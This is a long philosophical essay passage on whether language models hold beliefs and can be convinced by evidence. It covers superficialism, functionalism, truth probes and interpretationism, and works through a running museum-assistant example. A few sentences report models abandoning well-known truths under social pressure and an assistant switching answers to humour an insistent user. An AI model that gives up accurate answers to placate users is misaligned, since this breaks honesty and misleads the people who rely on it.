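Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”*, defends superficialism, the view that whether someone believes a proposition depends entirely on surface facts. These are facts about actual and potential behaviour, conscious experience, and cognitive states that we can ultimately understand in terms of behaviour and experience. Brain states and low-level cognitive architecture are below the surface and matter only because they support the pattern at the surface.

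In his intuitive defence, Schwitzgebel imagines an alien that sees an advertisement for plaid dungarees on our internet. It recoils in horror and says something that, judging by how it uses the words elsewhere, means that they are hideous. It would never buy a pair, except perhaps as a joke, and it thinks less of anyone who wears them. Its inner experiences are also like those of a human who hates them, but its low-level architecture is as different from ours as possible. Schwitzgebel expects most of us to say that the alien believes plaid dungarees are hideous. He then imagines a being with an architecture like ours but none of these tendencies, and nothing unusual, such as rehearsing a part in a play, explains their absence. He thinks we would say that this being lacks the belief.

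The alien example supports the claim that architecture doesn't matter. It gives much weaker support to the claim that a machine without experiences could have beliefs, because the alien is stipulated to have experiences like ours. Schwitzgebel accepts that people's intuitions probably differ about a being that behaves like a believer but has no experiences.

The **pragmatic** defence starts from why we care what people believe. If you know what a friend thinks of plaid dungarees, you can choose a better birthday present for her and guess what she may be privately thinking about your new boyfriend's outfit. Suppose we reserved "belief" for people with one kind of architecture and used "schmelief" for people with the same dispositions but a different architecture, so that Trina believes plaid dungarees are hideous while Jordan schmelieves it. We would soon need another word for what they have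 in common, and we would use that word most of the time, especially for new acquaintances whose architecture we didn't know. Schwitzgebel concludes that this common state is what we meant, or should have meant, by "belief".

The **scientific** defence is a reply to the objection that a serious theory of belief should describe the underlying mechanism. Schwitzgebel again compares belief to personality. It would be interesting to learn how human brains produce extraversion, but extraversion isn't whatever brain mechanism produces it, and personality psychologists aren't unscientific for studying it through dispositions.

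### The objection from cognitive science

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017), in *Against dispositionalism*, argue that superficialism leaves out the part of belief that explains anything. In their view, to believe something is to have a stored mental representation of it, and psychologists discover what makes that representation a belief by studying how such states are acquired, stored and changed.

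Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum argue first that dispositions can't cause what beliefs cause. A glass doesn't break just because it is fragile, since something also has to hit it. Similarly, some mental event has to trigger a disposition to go to the fridge. A dispositionalist can say that the state underlying the disposition is the cause, but they see no prospect of matching each belief to a type of brain state. The remaining candidates are mental representations, and a dispositionalist who accepts those as the causes has more or less accepted representationalism.

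They also describe experiments in which the form of a belief affects behaviour. People sort a pack of cards faster and with fewer errors when told to pile up the spades and clubs than when told to pile up the cards that are neither diamonds nor hearts. Both instructions pick out the same cards. If the sorters represent the task to themselves in a language-like form, the extra "not" explains the delay. A dispositionalist can report that some sorters are disposed to be slower, but this doesn't explain why they are slower.

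In a 1959 experiment on how beliefs change, Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith had people spend a long time turning knobs, then asked them to tell the next participants that the task was fun. Those paid $1 for the lie later said they had liked the task more than those paid $20 did. The standard explanation is that $20 was a good enough reason to lie, while people who had lied for $1 reconciled the lie with their belief that they were decent people by coming to believe that the task had been fun. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum take this and similar findings as evidence that beliefs are inner states with laws of their own, many of them surprising.

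They also explain Geraldine's case by saying that she has two contradictory beliefs stored in separate parts of her mind, and that different situations call up different ones. On their account, the clash between these beliefs also explains why she is so hard on her friend, whereas Schwitzgebel only describes her harshness.

Schwitzgebel replies that he does not object to research on cognitive architecture, but that it yields a science of humans, or of mammals. He thinks a general account of belief should leave room for aliens and future machines, and that even a sceptic about belief in AI should not settle the matter just by pointing to a difference in architecture. He also denies that "because" always introduces an inner cause. Saying that a glass broke because it was fragile, for example, is a perfectly good explanation.

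Schwitzgebel has his own objection to stored representations. *Representational Realism and the Problem of Tacit Belief* (2025), an excerpt from one of his papers, describes Cynthia, who believes that there are a few beers in her fridge. She presumably also believes that there are fewer than 100, fewer than 101, and so on without end, and she can't store a separate representation for each. Representationalists therefore say that she stores a few core beliefs and can quickly derive the rest. But people can also quickly derive things they don't yet believe. Anyone who knows the trick of adding the digits can work out that 112 isn't divisible by 3, though few had a belief about it before doing the sum. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think reaction times could help show which propositions a person has stored, because inference usually takes longer than retrieval. Schwitzgebel doubts that anyone could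 separate this difference from everything else that affects how fast people answer.

The experiments are good evidence that structured representations underlie much human belief, but weaker evidence that a being without such representations, or one that feels no discomfort about lying for a dollar, would believe nothing. The dispute affects what researchers should look for in language models, because if belief is a stored representation, they have to find it inside the network. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that current methods of looking for belief-like states inside models are too fragile to rely on without grounding in behaviour.

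### Belief* in a language model

Schwitzgebel includes phenomenal dispositions in the stereotype for a belief, so he holds that an entity with no conscious experiences could be at best an in-between believer. He expects researchers to disagree for a long time about whether AI systems are conscious. Meanwhile, people will want to say what a chatbot "thinks" about some question, because doing so helps them predict what it will do.

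For this purpose, Schwitzgebel introduces *belief\**, pronounced with the asterisk by anyone careful enough. A system has a belief\* if it has the right behavioural dispositions, plus cognitive dispositions that we can describe in terms of behavioural ones. The term makes no commitment about consciousness. A language model might have a belief\* that P if it meets five conditions:

1. When someone asks it directly about P, it consistently answers that P, in one wording or another.
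2. It frequently outputs P, or text that fits with P, when P is relevant to something else it is writing.
3. It rarely denies P or produces what would read as a claim not to know, and it rarely denies anything that follows straightforwardly from P given its other beliefs\*.
4. When P and its other beliefs\* straightforwardly imply Q, and Q matters to what it is about to write, it commonly outputs Q or enters a state that makes it easier to output Q later.
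5. These dispositions are relatively stable, unless someone presents new evidence against P.

Schwitzgebel says the conditions are imprecise and considers this a strength, since human beliefs and personality traits are imprecise too. Meeting the conditions takes much more than a correct answer. A model that answers "Paris" when asked for the capital of France, but recommends the Louvre to a tourist who wants to avoid the capital, meets the first condition and fails others.

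The last condition matters most for the argument about convincing because it separates evidence from everything else that might change an answer. If a model drops P because the user is annoyed, that counts against its ever having had a belief\* that P, but dropping P because the user has produced good evidence against it does not. How a system responds to evidence is therefore part of what makes its state a belief\*.

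Read literally, the fifth condition only *allows* the model to change its answer when it gets new evidence. A model that kept repeating P whatever the evidence would still meet it. But the other conditions restrict such a model. Suppose it has the beliefs\* that the museum's notices are accurate and that a new notice announces Monday opening. It follows straightforwardly that the museum is open on Mondays, so by the fourth condition the model should commonly say so when this matters. If it keeps saying "closed", it either violates that condition or lacks one of those two beliefs\*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Grace Helton and Carolina Flores argue that believing something entails being able to update one's beliefs rationally.

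### Schwitzgebel's verdict and later evidence

In March 2025, Schwitzgebel judged that language models didn't meet these conditions in general. He asked ChatGPT 4.5 whether waffles are better than eggs. It sometimes favoured one, sometimes the other, and sometimes gave no preference until pressed. He also asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. In one reply, it answered iron, with atomic number 27, then listed iron as 26 and cobalt as 27, and concluded that the answer was cobalt.

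For common knowledge, such as that Paris is the capital of France, he found the models' answers very stable and well connected to their other output. He thought this was probably enough for belief\*. He found it hard to say where a model's beliefs\* end and its "wobbly responding" begins, and he doubted that any sharp criterion would work.

Developers have since replaced both models several times, and it would be surprising if a late-2026 flagship model still gave such confused answers about manganese. The waffle example is different. A model that gives varying answers about breakfast may have no belief\* about which breakfast is better, as many people don't, and this tells us little about its answers on chemistry.

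Later evidence on stability is less favourable to the models. Sokol and colleagues got models to give up some truths as widely known as the capital of France. General doubts about what a model can know might count as evidence of a sort, since they bear on how far it should trust its own answers, but an appeal to friendship is no evidence about the shape of the Earth. So even for common knowledge, the models' dispositions were less stable than short exchanges would suggest. But the fifth condition requires only relative stability, and any replies that were unmarked pretence would not count against the models.

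The shifts that Geng and colleagues measured in GPT-5 are harder to interpret because they followed debates, which contain arguments. If GPT-5 changed its position because of a good argument, the change is compatible with the fifth condition. We can't tell from the percentages alone how often this happened.

### The museum again

The four versions of the museum example can end in the same words and the same plan but still differ in belief\*, because belief\* depends on the wider pattern of dispositions.

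In version (d), if the retraining worked well, the assistant says "open" in every conversation, plans accordingly and draws the right conclusions. It then has a belief\* that the museum is open. Schwitzgebel says that a believer's causal history doesn't matter as long as the dispositions are there, so it makes no difference that nobody gave the assistant a reason. We can therefore use the account to establish that a belief\* is present, but not whether anyone was convinced.

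In version (c), the traveller has asked the assistant to pretend. The assistant's statements depart from the stereotype for believing that the museum is closed, but the pretence excuses them, much as the bomb excuses Joe. Whether the assistant still has the old belief\* depends on what it does outside the pretence. If the traveller asks whether to buy a real ticket for Monday and the assistant advises against it, it still has that belief\*.

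In version (b), the traveller merely insists, and the assistant may or may not keep its belief\* that the museum is closed. Suppose the traveller's sister then borrows the phone and politely asks whether to bring her children to the museum on Monday. If the assistant warns her that it will probably be closed, it was only humouring the traveller and has kept its belief\*. If it tells her to come at ten, its dispositions have shifted without any evidence, so its belief\* was shaky at best. Its new answer may be no firmer, if the sister could reverse it by insisting just as stubbornly. The assistant would then be like Geraldine, somewhere between having the belief\* and lacking it.

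In version (a), the traveller has pasted in the museum's notice. Suppose the assistant now says "open" however the question is put, infers that the museum café is probably open too, and keeps its answer when the traveller grumbles. Then, for the rest of that conversation at least, it behaves as a system with the new belief\* would. Suppose also that it goes back to "closed" when the traveller sees that the notice is five years old. That fits the fifth condition, and the dispositional account of basing would predict it if the belief\* was based on the notice. The assistant would have changed a belief\* because of a reason. Whether it would also have been convinced depends on whether conviction requires the conscious part of the stereotype, which belief\* leaves out.

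## Belief as a functional role or a stored representation

Early dispositionalists could not define beliefs one at a time by behaviour, because what people do also depends on their desires and other beliefs. Functionalists accept this and define these mental states together. On their view, a state is the belief that it is raining because of its *functional role*, which consists of what usually causes it, what it usually causes, and how it interacts with other mental states. Seeing rain or reading a forecast usually causes this belief. It leads to other beliefs, such as that the washing is getting wet, and together with a desire to stay dry it leads people to pick up umbrellas. Any state with this role is the belief that it is raining, whether it occurs in neurons or in silicon.

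### How Lewis avoids circularity

The philosopher David Armstrong gave an early version of this view in 1968. Lewis (1972), in *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications*, quotes Armstrong's definition of a mental state as one "apt for bringing about a certain sort of behaviour". Armstrong added that, in some cases, certain stimuli are apt to bring about the state.

Such definitions look circular because each seems to presuppose another. The belief that it is raining is partly a state that makes people take umbrellas if they want to stay dry, and wanting to stay dry is partly a state that makes people take umbrellas if they believe it is raining.

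David Lewis answered with a detective story. A detective gathers everyone in a country house and explains how X, Y and Z murdered Mr. Body. X was once Body's partner in the gold fields of Uganda. Y set a time bomb in the attic, and X gave Z a lead pipe in the billiard room. The listeners have never heard these three names, and the detective doesn't define them, but everyone soon understands them because X is whoever did what X does in the story, and the same goes for Y and Z. If Plum, Peacock and Mustard did these things and no other trio did, then X is Plum, Y is Peacock and Z is Mustard. The story describes X partly by what X did with Z, and Z partly by what Z did with X, but the listeners can still understand both names because the rest of the story is about attics, bombs and pipes, which they already understand.

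Lewis treats everyday psychology as a story of this kind, which consists of all the platitudes that everyone knows about what causes mental states and what they cause. Here is a tiny part of it, in which *b* is the belief that it is raining, *u* is the belief that umbrellas keep people dry, and *d* is the desire to stay dry:

1. Seeing rain tends to cause *b*.
2. *b*, *u* and *d* together tend to make a person take an umbrella.

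Call this theory T(*b*, *u*, *d*). If we replace the three names with variables and say that some states fit, we get what philosophers call the theory's Ramsey sentence, after Frank Ramsey:

∃x ∃y ∃z T(x, y, z)

This sentence mentions rain and umbrellas but no beliefs or desires. As Block, in *Troubles with Functionalism*, points out, Lewis's method eliminates the mental words from the definitions and keeps the words for inputs and outputs. We can now define all three states together:

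(*b*, *u*, *d*) = the only (x, y, z) such that T(x, y, z)

The definition fails with just these two platitudes because the second treats *u* and *d* exactly alike. If some trio of states fits the theory, the same trio with the last two swapped fits it too. Lewis says that if two different trios fitted the detective's story, he would be inclined to call the story false and say that the names refer to nobody. We can fix this by adding platitudes that distinguish the belief from the desire. For example, keeping dry under an umbrella tends to cause *u*, while being cold and soaked tends to cause *d*. The full theory contains a huge number of platitudes, so two sets of states are much less likely to fit it equally well.

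The theory doesn't have to be perfect either. If the detective gets the time of the attic visit wrong, "Y" still refers to Peacock, because Peacock comes close enough to fitting the story. Language models need this allowance to count as having beliefs, since some platitudes about belief are false of them. For example, a model that takes in only text never sees rain. Lewis admits that "close enough" is hard to analyse, and people can reasonably disagree about whether a language model's states come close enough to fitting the platitudes.

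### Common sense or the science of human minds

Lewis and Armstrong took the roles of mental states from common knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) calls their view analytic functionalism, because this common knowledge is supposed to give the meanings of words like "belief". Psychofunctionalists take the roles from cognitive psychology instead, including facts that nobody could know without doing experiments.

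According to analytic functionalism, a machine literally believes that the museum is closed on Mondays if one of its states comes close enough to playing the whole everyday role of that belief. If this is right, functional beliefs are literal beliefs, so a defender of premise 2 can't concede that language models have functional beliefs and still deny that they have literal ones. The defender has to show that no state of the model plays the role.

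The usual objection to analytic functionalism is that it attributes mental states to too many things. Block suggested that something like the economy of Bolivia might have states that stand in the right causal relations, yet few people think an economy believes anything. One reply is that common sense contains more than the platitudes that come to mind immediately. With careful questioning, people can recognise finer distinctions they had never put into words.

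Psychofunctionalism is much stricter. Fodor's example was the decay of memory traces, which psychologists posit to explain forgetting and which stress affects in particular ways. Suppose the science of human belief includes laws like that one, or like the finding that people who lie for a dollar tend to end up believing the lie. A language model that didn't follow these laws wouldn't have beliefs, even if it reasoned and planned flawlessly. Block calls this kind of result "chauvinistic", but many psychofunctionalists accept that only creatures with a psychology like ours share our mental states. They still have to decide how similar it must be. Requiring a model to follow the laws about stress would exclude every current model, while requiring only a few general laws about how people make inferences might not.

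The two views also differ over what it is to be convinced. Suppose the traveller pastes in the museum's notice. On the analytic version, the assistant is convinced if reading the notice produces a state with the role of believing what the notice says, and that state leads to another with the role of believing that the museum is open on Mondays. Any belief's role includes leading to further beliefs. A psychofunctionalist would also want the step from one state to the other to follow the laws that psychologists find when people change their minds. Neither view implies that retraining the assistant convinces it. Retraining might well produce a state with the right role, since a role concerns what *usually* causes a state, but the assistant would not have reached that state on the basis of a reason.

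### The right behaviour from a lookup table

Block imagined a conversation machine that looks up all its replies, to test whether sensible behaviour is enough for intelligence. Its programmers have unlimited time and write out every typed conversation of up to an hour in which one party always replies sensibly. When someone types a remark, A, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with A and prints the next line, B. If the person then types C, the machine finds a conversation that begins with A, B and C, and prints the next line. Nobody could build this machine, because the list would have more entries than there are particles in the universe. Block's point was that it could converse as well as a person and have no intelligence.

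Suppose the traveller shows Block's machine the notice. The machine accepts the correction and suggests lunch in the museum café, then withdraws both when the traveller sees that the notice is five years old. Until the hour runs out, it behaves just like a system that has changed its belief\* for a good reason.

Functionalists can deny that Block's machine believes anything. On Lewis's account, a belief is one of many states that cause one another and together cause behaviour. At any moment, the machine has a single relevant state, which is its place in the list. It has no separate state about the museum's opening hours that could combine with one about what the traveller wants. A programmer, not the machine, inferred that the café is open from the fact that the museum is, and wrote down the answer in advance. On this view, the notice doesn't convince the machine, because the machine makes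 no inference.

One could reply that our reactions to such a machine are weak evidence, since we have never met anything that converses well without working anything out. If Block's machine existed, people might find it natural and useful to say that it believed things. But anyone who shares Block's reaction has to look at how a system produces its answers to judge whether it has beliefs. That includes language models, even though they are not lookup tables.

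### Fodor and the belief box

The American philosopher Jerry Fodor argued in *The Language of Thought* (1975) that thinking is computation over mental representations that have parts and a grammar, much as sentences do. In his view, to believe that the museum is closed on Mondays is to have a representation with that content and to use it as believers use what they believe.

Philosophers often picture this as a *belief box*, a phrase they owe to Stephen Schiffer. Someone who believes that the museum is closed has a mental sentence to that effect in the belief box. Someone who wants it to be closed has the same sentence in the desire box. The boxes are not places in the brain. To say that a sentence is in the belief box is to say that the person reasons from it and acts on it as true. So Fodor also needs a functional role, but he adds that a representation has to fill it. (Bilgin and colleagues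 borrowed the name for a list of statements in a prompt.)

Some AI systems have something very like a belief box whose contents anyone can read. In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) discuss the characters in Smallville, a simulated town that a research group built by connecting a language model to a memory file. The program records each character's observations in ordinary sentences, uses the model to pick out the important and relevant ones, and has the model plan the character's day from them. One character started with the goal of throwing a Valentine's Day party, then went round town inviting people and asking what they would like to do there. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that the best candidate for such a character's belief that P is a sentence stating P in the memory file.

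The sentence can't be a belief by itself, though. It wouldn't be one if the program never passed it to the model, or if the model didn't use it when planning. A developer could also type a new sentence into the file, which might give the character a new belief without convincing it of anything.

For Fodor, the difference lies in how the sentence gets into the box. A believer convinced by the notice has a sentence about the notice in the box and derives from it the sentence "The museum is open on Mondays", which replaces the old one. The mechanism that operates on the sentences has to draw this conclusion, since the Tortoise could put any number of sentences in his box and still not draw it.

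### How truth probes work

An ordinary chatbot has no explicit list of beliefs, so researchers look for them in its activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes text. Their main tool is the truth probe, a simple classifier they train to tell true statements from false ones.

To make one, researchers collect statements whose truth nobody disputes, such as "Paris is the capital of France" and "Rome is the capital of France", and run them through the model. At a given layer, the model's activation for the last token is a list of thousands of numbers, *h*. The researchers record *h* for every statement and label it true or false. They then search for another list of numbers, *w*, and a constant, *c*, such that

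*w* · *h* + *c*

is positive for the true statements and negative for the false ones. (To calculate *w* · *h*, one multiplies each number in *w* by the matching number in *h* and adds up the results.) If one thinks of the activations as points in space, *w* is a direction, and true statements lie further along it than false ones. Finally, the researchers test the probe on new statements. The probe receives only *h* and never the words. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, compare it to telling from a brain scan whether someone believes a claim.

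They also explain why researchers would want to look inside a language model. Economists can find out what people believe by offering them bets, but a model can't collect winnings and may not care about money. Researchers can, however, read and change every number in a model, which nobody can do with a brain.

### Four requirements on a belief-like representation

A probe can sort statements correctly without detecting a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein propose that a representation is belief-like to the extent that it meets four requirements.

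**Accuracy** requires the representation to be right about things the model can be expected to get right. Otherwise we couldn't explain the model's success by its true beliefs. Levinstein and Herrmann had earlier tested probes by Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell that did well on statements such as "Paris is the capital of France". When they added negated statements, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, so the probes weren't detecting truth in general. Isolating truth is difficult because many other properties coincide with it in any list of settled facts, such as being easy to verify online.

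**Coherence.** The representation should be logically consistent. If the probe gives "Paris is in France" a high score, it should give "Paris is not in France" a low one, and it should score "the cup is to the right of the dog" the same as "the dog is to the left of the cup". Collin Burns and colleagues trained probes mainly for coherence, without labels showing which statements were true, but Levinstein and Herrmann found that these probes also failed on sentences rephrased with negations. Even perfect coherence wouldn't be enough for belief, because a model could keep perfectly coherent track of what is true in the Sherlock Holmes stories without believing that Holmes existed.

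**Uniformity.** The model should represent truth the same way for every subject, so that a probe trained on statements about cities also works on statements about plants. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found that, in some cases, the direction separating true from false statements about cities differed between positive and negated statements. Herrmann and Levinstein count this as weak evidence against uniformity. They call the requirement pragmatic. A model that represented truth differently for each subject might still track it, but we would struggle to read those representations. Failing this requirement is therefore weaker evidence against belief than failing the others.

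The **use** criterion requires the model to rely on the representation to produce its output. Suppose a user who is going out in the rain asks whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. Researchers alter the model's activations so that its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" shifts toward false. If the model now recommends the newspaper, that is evidence that it uses the representation. If it still recommends the umbrella, the representation fails the test, and the probe may have found information that the model has but doesn't use.

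None of these requirements is about how a representation should *change*, which is what matters most for being convinced. Herrmann and Levinstein discuss this but leave it open. The standard Bayesian rule is that after learning E, one's new confidence in any proposition H should equal one's old confidence in H given E:

P₁(H) = P₀(H | E)

Suppose the assistant is 10% confident that the museum opens on Mondays. It also thinks a notice announcing Monday opening would appear 90% of the time if the museum were open and 5% of the time if it were closed. When it sees the notice, its confidence should rise to 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.045), or about 67%. A representation could meet all four requirements before and after the notice, yet the confidence it encodes could change by the wrong amount, or change just as much because the traveller got angry.

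### Later results from probes

Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, tested language models against all four requirements. They trained linear probes on both the main stream of activations that runs through a model's layers and single attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. The large models did well on accuracy. On use, pushing the activations along a probe's direction reliably changed what the models did next. On uniformity, training probes on varied data produced directions that worked across subjects. Coherence was only moderate. The results for single heads were especially encouraging. Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that models can have propositional attitudes on some standard accounts of belief, including a minimal form of functionalism.

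These results are much better than the earlier failures, but the weakest is on the requirement closest to following an argument. To be convinced by the notice, a system has to make its view of the museum consistent with its view of the notice, and it may not do this reliably if its representations are only moderately coherent. The result on use is also limited, because it shows that the models respond when researchers push them along a certain direction, but they may not rely on that direction without that intervention.

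Another finding may explain part of the trouble with negation. Friedman and Duede describe work by Bürger and colleagues, who found two directions related to truth where others had looked for one. Both separate true statements from false ones, but one reverses when a statement contains a negation. The table uses made-up numbers to illustrate how this could mislead a probe.

| Statement | General direction | Direction that flips | Sum |
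|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is the capital of France. (true) | +1 | +1 | +2 |
| Rome is the capital of France. (false) | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Rome is not the capital of France. (true) | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Paris is not the capital of France. (false) | −1 | +1 | 0 |

The first two statements fit both directions equally well, so a probe trained only on them might learn to use the sum. It would then sort statements without negations perfectly and do no better than chance on the rest, even though the first column always contains the right answer. This can't be the whole explanation, because Levinstein and Herrmann still found failures after including some negated sentences in the probes' training data. But it does show that a probe's poor performance is weak evidence that the model has no good representation.

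### Representations without settled action

Goldstein and Levinstein argue in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that language models have internal representations of the world, and that it remains open whether the models act in the organised way that beliefs and desires require.

Much of their evidence for representations comes from a small model called Othello-GPT. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained it on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without describing the board or the rules. The model learned to produce legal moves, and probes classified each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty from its activations, with an error rate of 1.7%.

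The researchers changed the activations so that they encoded a different board. The model's predicted moves changed to suit the new board, so it had been using this information itself. The probes alone could not show this, because the activations might contain only the list of moves, and a probe might learn the rules and work out the board from that. The model also handled games that began with a kind of opening move that the researchers had left out of its training, which would be surprising if it had only memorised games.

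Goldstein and Levinstein use such results to argue that models meet the conditions in several leading theories of representation, including two of Fodor's: that representations have causal powers, and that they affect behaviour in ways that resemble ordinary reasoning. The second is harder to establish. Some researchers think that Othello-GPT chooses its moves using thousands of narrow rules rather than a few general principles. It would still be very different from Block's machine, because the rules operate on a representation of the board. But Goldstein and Levinstein accept that relying on so many narrow rules may make the system's behaviour less like that of a thinker.

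The evidence on action has improved since 2024, when Herrmann and Levinstein wrote that language models don't plan over the long term. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) describe coding agents that break a large task into parts, write and test programs, and try something else when a plan fails. The agent's goals and its beliefs about the code are a natural explanation for this behavior.

Goldstein and Levinstein still have doubts. A coding agent gets its goals from the user's instructions, and it typically starts each session without any memory of the last one. This seems a better reason to doubt that it has desires of its own than to doubt that it has beliefs, since an employee who works toward someone else's goals still needs beliefs about how to reach them. They think the most serious problem is instability. If a slight change in wording leads to very different behaviour, it is hard to explain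 the behaviour by one set of beliefs and desires. One possible answer is that each conversation involves a different agent with its own beliefs. Another is that the beliefs are stable but the model doesn't always say what it believes.

### Why internal findings need behaviour

Friedman and Duede doubt that probes could ever settle the matter, because a representation can meet all four of Herrmann and Levinstein's requirements and still not be a belief. It might be an *acceptance*, which means treating something as true for some purpose, whether or not one believes it. An accountant may accept the worst forecast to draw up a budget. What the accountant accepts guides the calculations and has to be reasonably consistent, so someone using a probe might well mistake it for a belief.

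According to Friedman and Duede, we distinguish belief from acceptance by watching people in different situations. A belief responds to evidence and stays much the same across contexts, while an acceptance varies with what is at stake. Friedman and Duede don't see how current probes could detect this difference. They also worry that researchers find the concepts they look for. In the Othello work, for example, probes gave very different results depending on whether researchers looked for black and white squares or for "mine" and "yours".

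They draw a comparison with research on weakly electric fish, which sense their surroundings through an electric field. Scientists first studied the fish's responses by applying signals to the whole body. They learned only after watching the fish hunt that these broad signals were mostly communication and that prey produce narrow ones. When the scientists applied narrow signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed.

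This is a good reason to combine the two kinds of evidence, but not to stop looking inside the model. A functionalist or a representationalist can't rely on behaviour alone, because Block's machine could pass any behavioural test of an hour or less. The requirement of use already involves behaviour, but researchers usually check it with a few prompts of the same kind. Friedman and Duede want to vary the instructions, the tools and the earlier conversation.

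Suppose a probe reads "open" after the assistant has seen the notice, and the assistant puts the museum in Monday's plan. Changing the stakes could show whether it has been convinced or has only accepted the notice for planning purposes. A solitary traveller who finds the doors locked can go to the market instead, but a teacher who brings fifty children three hours by coach has a serious problem. If the assistant lowers its estimate that the museum is open just because a mistake would do the teacher more harm, it was treating the notice as true only when little depended on it. Advising the teacher to phone ahead wouldn't be enough to show this, since anyone who is only 90% sure would do the same.

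## Belief as what makes behaviour predictable

Interpretationists think a system has the beliefs that best make sense of its behaviour as rational, and that having them requires no further state. Functionalists and representationalists, by contrast, treat the museum assistant's behaviour as evidence about a state inside it. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini name Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett as defenders of interpretationism, and see only a difference of emphasis between it and the kind of dispositionalism that counts only behaviour. A dispositionalist can check whether someone fits the pattern for a single belief, while an interpretationist looks for a whole set of beliefs and desires that together predict what someone will do.

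### Dennett's intentional stance

In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) describes three ways to predict what something will do. From the *physical stance*, we use its material make-up and the laws of nature, as a cook does when predicting what will happen to a pot left on the burner. From the *design stance*, we assume that it will work as designed. Almost anyone can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery, though the prediction may fail if someone fills the clock with liquid helium. From the *intentional stance*, we treat the thing as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe, given its situation and purpose, and what it ought to want. Then we predict that it will act to further its goals in light of its beliefs.

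Dennett's main rule for working out a system's beliefs is to attribute to it all the truths that matter to its interests and that its experience has made available. That is why nobody believes a man who watched someone load a gun and then says he didn't know it was loaded. A false belief needs a special explanation, which consists mostly of true beliefs. For example, someone may believe a falsehood because he believes that Jones told him so, that Jones is clever, and that Jones had no wish to deceive him. The interpreter starts by assuming perfect rationality and lowers the standard as the behaviour requires.

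Dennett says that anything whose behaviour we can predict reliably and in great detail with the intentional strategy is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer". He doesn't think this makes belief a matter of taste, because whether the strategy works on a particular system is an objective fact, just as it is an objective fact that astrology doesn't work for predicting what people will do. The only way to find out whether the intentional strategy works on a system is to try it.

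In version (a) of the museum example, the notice has entered the context window, so by Dennett's rule we should attribute to the assistant the belief that the museum opens on Mondays. If we add a desire to plan a good day, we can predict the ten o'clock visit. In version (b), where the traveller merely insists, at least two interpretations fit the new plan. The assistant may now believe that the museum is open because it takes the traveller to know the city, or it may still believe that the museum is closed and want to end the quarrel. These interpretations lead to different predictions. If the traveller asks whether to bet a friend the price of lunch that the museum will be open, an assistant that trusts the traveller should be in favour, while one that only wants to end the quarrel has a reason to advise against it.

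### Davidson's principle of charity

Davidson came to interpretationism from a question about language. He imagined an interpreter who knows neither what a speaker's words mean nor what the speaker believes. When Kurt says "Es regnet", she could guess what the sentence meant if she knew what he believed, or tell what he believed if she knew what it meant. To get started, she has to assume that Kurt is mostly consistent and mostly right about his surroundings. If he says "Es regnet" mainly when it is raining nearby, she can then take it to mean that it is raining.

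This assumption is the *principle of charity*. Davidson didn't regard it as a courtesy that an interpreter could withhold. If no interpretation of a creature's behaviour gives it beliefs that are largely consistent and true by our standards, he argued, we have no reason to think that it believes anything at all. (He also held that a believer needs the concept of belief, which is a much stricter requirement.)

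The principle of charity allows for some mistakes. If a language model says something false about a minor poet, an interpreter can still attribute beliefs to it, including beliefs about poetry. But every error or contradiction makes the interpretation less successful, and if they turned up everywhere, the interpretation would have nothing left to explain.

### McCarthy's thermostat

The computer scientist John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", was willing to attribute beliefs to very simple machines. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, McCarthy (1979) says that doing so is *legitimate* when it gives the same information about a machine that it would give about a person, and *useful* when it helps us understand, predict or repair the machine. He thought that even thermostats could have beliefs, and suggested that a thermostat can have exactly three: that the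 room is too cold, too hot or OK (McCarthy, 1983).

The philosopher John Searle found this absurd. In a passage reprinted in Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024), he calls it his favourite example of exaggerated claims for computers and says he admires McCarthy's courage.

McCarthy wanted to attribute mental qualities one at a time, so he could say that a thermostat had three beliefs without saying that it had a mind, or beliefs about its beliefs. He thought such attributions were most straightforward for machines we understand, like thermostats, but most useful for those we don't. Even with a complete listing of a program, he argued, we might be unable to observe its present state, and a simulation of the program and its surroundings might run a billion times too slowly. It might also be easier to find a fault by asking what the program wrongly believes. These reasons apply well to language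 models. Nobody can work out by hand, from a model's billions of weights, what itinerary it will write for next Monday, but if we say it believes that the museum is closed, we can predict at once that it will leave the museum out.

Dennett also applies the intentional stance to thermostats and much else. He says that a closed clam will not relax its grip "until it is convinced that the danger has passed", and that gardeners in places with late spring storms should plant apple trees that are cautious about concluding that spring has come. If fitting such a description were enough for being convinced, the argument that language models can't be convinced would fail immediately, but we would also lose any interesting distinction between a model and a clam.

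Jonathan Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, proposes a stricter condition. We should explain behaviour by beliefs and desires only if they unite actions that no single mechanism does. An animal looks for food in many ways, in response to many different sights and smells. "It wants food and does what it thinks will get it" covers all of this behaviour, and it is implausible that one chemical process covers exactly the same range. A simple thermostat fails the condition because the same mechanism closes the switch every time, so saying that it believes the room is too cold adds nothing to a description of that mechanism.

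Dennett suggests improving the thermostat gradually. We could give it eyes to notice shivering occupants, ears to hear people say how cold the house was, and the job of buying fuel from the cheapest reliable supplier. He sees no single moment at which real belief begins. A thermostat that listened to what people said about the cold and weighed it against what it saw would be a much better candidate for being convinced than one that relies on a bending metal strip. A language model, which responds to the same fact in thousands of different ways, would also be a much better candidate.

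### Sixteen prompts for each case

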